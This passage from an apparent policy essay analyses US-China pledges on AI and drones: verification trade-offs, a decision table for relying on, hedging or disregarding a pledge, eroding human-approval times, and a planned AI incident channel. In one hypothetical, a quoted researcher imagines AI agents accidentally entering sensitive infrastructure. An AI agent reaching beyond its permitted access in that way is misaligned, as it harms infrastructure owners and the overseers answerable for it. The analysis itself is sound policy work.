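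His example is an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any large training run in advance. To check compliance, each side would want to know how many chips the other has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From this it could also work out how quickly the other could mobilise its computers in an emergency, and which sites are used for secret work. Even very short reports can reveal a lot if there are enough of them. For example, a pattern of outages would show how reliable the other side's chips are. A rival can also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

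Daley thinks a state with these worries will share less, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. The rival then asks for more access, which makes the first state more worried about spying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can point to the remaining doubt and insist on more checks. A technically better monitor could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

He proposes designing the monitoring to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and letting the monitored state check what the monitor collected and kept. He also wants the two sides to test such systems together before they start negotiating a treaty. He admits that nobody knows whether the separation would work against a determined state.

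The tools Harack hopes for are roughly the ones Daley says an agreement would need, so the two disagree less than it seems. Until someone has tested those tools against a capable opponent, the official should assume a low chance of catching a violator. She should also ask how soon she would learn of a violation. Daley points out that a warning comes too late once a state has trained and copied a forbidden model. If the limit is a pledge about drones, the first good evidence of a violation might come after a battle.

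### Rely, hedge or disregard

Relying on a pledge means planning as if the rival will keep it. Hedging means keeping the pledge oneself while preparing for the rival to break it, for example by training extra operators, buying jam-resistant radio links, and protecting vehicles with nets and decoys. Disregarding the pledge means planning as if it did not exist, and letting one's own drones attack without approval from the first day of a war.

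The losses in the next table are invented. Disregarding the pledge causes a large loss even if the rival would have complied, because unsupervised drones make more mistakes and the rival will probably drop its own pledge in response.

| Response | Loss if the rival complies | Loss if it doesn't | Expected loss at 64% confidence | Expected loss at 93% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely | 0 | 100 | 36 | 7 |
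| Hedge | 8 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Disregard | 30 | 35 | 32 | 30 |

With these losses, the official should hedge if her confidence is between about 19 and 88 per cent. She should rely on the pledge if her confidence is higher and disregard the pledge if it is lower.

The range also shows when monitoring is worth paying for. At her starting estimate of 60 per cent, the official would hedge. With the system that catches 20 per cent of violators, a clean year would move her to 64 per cent and an alarm would move her to 27 per cent. She would hedge in both cases, so a year of its reports would be useless for this decision. With the system that catches 90 per cent, a clean year would move her to 93 per cent, where she could rely on the pledge, and an alarm would move her to 8 per cent, where she should disregard the pledge.

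The thresholds change with the stakes. If drones are a small part of the rival's army, the loss from a broken promise might be 20 instead of 100, and relying on the pledge could be sensible at 64 per cent or even less. A breach of the promise about nuclear launch could be catastrophic, but the best protection is to have weapons that survive an attack, and a nuclear state wants those with or without a promise. An official could therefore be quite confident in that promise and still have no reason to change the plans.

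### How planners can empty an honest pledge

A worst-case planner looks only at the largest loss in each row, which is 100 for relying, 40 for hedging and 35 for disregarding, so he disregards the pledge. He would do so even if he were 99 per cent sure that the rival would comply, when the expected loss is about 30 for disregarding and 1 for relying. Even good monitoring could not change his decision. If the rival's planners reason the same way, both armies will let their drones attack without approval, although both governments meant to keep their word.

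The pledge can also become empty without anyone breaking it. Suppose two armies each allow their operators two minutes to approve an attack. Each suspects that the other secretly allows half as long and decides to match it, so both cut the time to one minute and then, with the same suspicion, to 30 seconds. After five rounds, both allow less than four seconds. As in the earlier example of missile forces, neither side wanted an advantage. An operator still presses the button every time, so both presidents can truthfully say that a human is involved.

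An army therefore does better to hedge in ways that don't speed up its own approvals. Nets, decoys and extra operators protect it without making its drones more dangerous to anyone. The army could also develop an unassisted mode and keep it switched off, but the rival can't see that the mode is off and may conclude that the pledge is already worthless.

### What an unverified pledge can still do

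A government can turn a pledge into orders for its own forces. Engineers then design the approval step into the weapon, instructors teach it, and an officer who skips it can face punishment. Governments can issue such orders without an agreement, as the Pentagon did in 2012 when it ordered that autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. But an international promise makes such an order more awkward to cancel quietly.

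A pledge also gives other states a standard to cite when they complain. American officials who complained about Soviet radar signals in the 1970s could cite an article of the ABM Treaty. An American complaining under the Shenzhen understanding could cite only a television interview by the US treasury secretary.

The understanding will have limited use for either purpose until somebody writes it down. Having each government publish the order it has given its own forces might be easier than negotiating a common text. The two orders could differ, and neither side would have to admit inspectors. Soldiers would know from the published order what their government has promised, though publication would not prove that they obey it.

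### The incident channel

A pledge can also support warnings about accidents. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that both governments published similar accounts of the agreement, so it is better documented than the understanding on military decisions two months later. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, Bessent said in November that the two countries were still building the channel and that each would use it to notify the other quickly of serious incidents involving its own models.

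Neither government has said what counts as an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would give. Stephen Wu, an investor, told the news agency AFP that it would also matter who handles communication on each side. A technical specialist could explain what a runaway program is doing but might not be able to reach the president, while a diplomat might be able to reach the president but not explain the program.

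The channel would be most useful when an AI system does something that looks like an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagines AI agents accidentally getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He says it is unclear how either government could convince the other that the intrusion was unintentional.

A phone call that merely claims the intrusion was an accident would not help the victim much, since an attacker would make the same call. If the victim thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely, and expects 90 per cent of governments to call and deny intent after an accident and 80 per cent to do so after an attack, the call raises the chance of an accident only from 50 to 53 per cent.

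The caller could instead report the intrusion before the victim has found it, hand over the agents' logs and explain how to shut the agents out. Doing this would ruin an attacker's operation. If 70 per cent of governments that had an accident would make such a report, but only 10 per cent of attackers would, receiving one raises the chance that the intrusion was an accident to about 88 per cent. The two governments would therefore do well to agree in advance on what a notification should contain, so that a caller who leaves out the logs has to explain why.

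The United States and China also need to take each other's calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis. Routine calls about small incidents would help, partly because each side would learn what an honest report from the other normally looks like.

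The channel is unlikely to grow into a system of inspections soon. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said after the September summit that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

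### The case against unverified pledges

Sceptics think that such pledges create false confidence, and can cite the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Officials who hedge at first may also find it hard to continue. Each year without a detected violation makes nets and spare operators look like a waste of money, even if the monitoring was unlikely to catch one. In the example above, relying on the pledge at 60 per cent confidence has an expected loss of 40, compared with about 21 for hedging.

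Another objection is that the pledge may restrict one side more than the other. American journalists, courts and members of Congress can expose a breach by their own government, but China's press cannot. The United States might then keep its operators in place while China quietly removed them. This objection is strongest for fast engagements, where waiting is a real disadvantage. It matters much less for attacks on bridges or for the decision to start a war.

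These are good arguments against relying on the pledge but weaker ones against making it, because a government can promise human approval where waiting does little harm, hedge where it does more, and still get the benefits of clear orders and an incident channel. But the sceptics are right that this takes discipline. As a safeguard, the official can record, when the pledge is made, how likely she thinks monitors are to catch a breach. If a budget office later proposes cutting the army's drone defences because there have been no violations, she can use that estimate to show how little five years without a detected breach prove about compliance.
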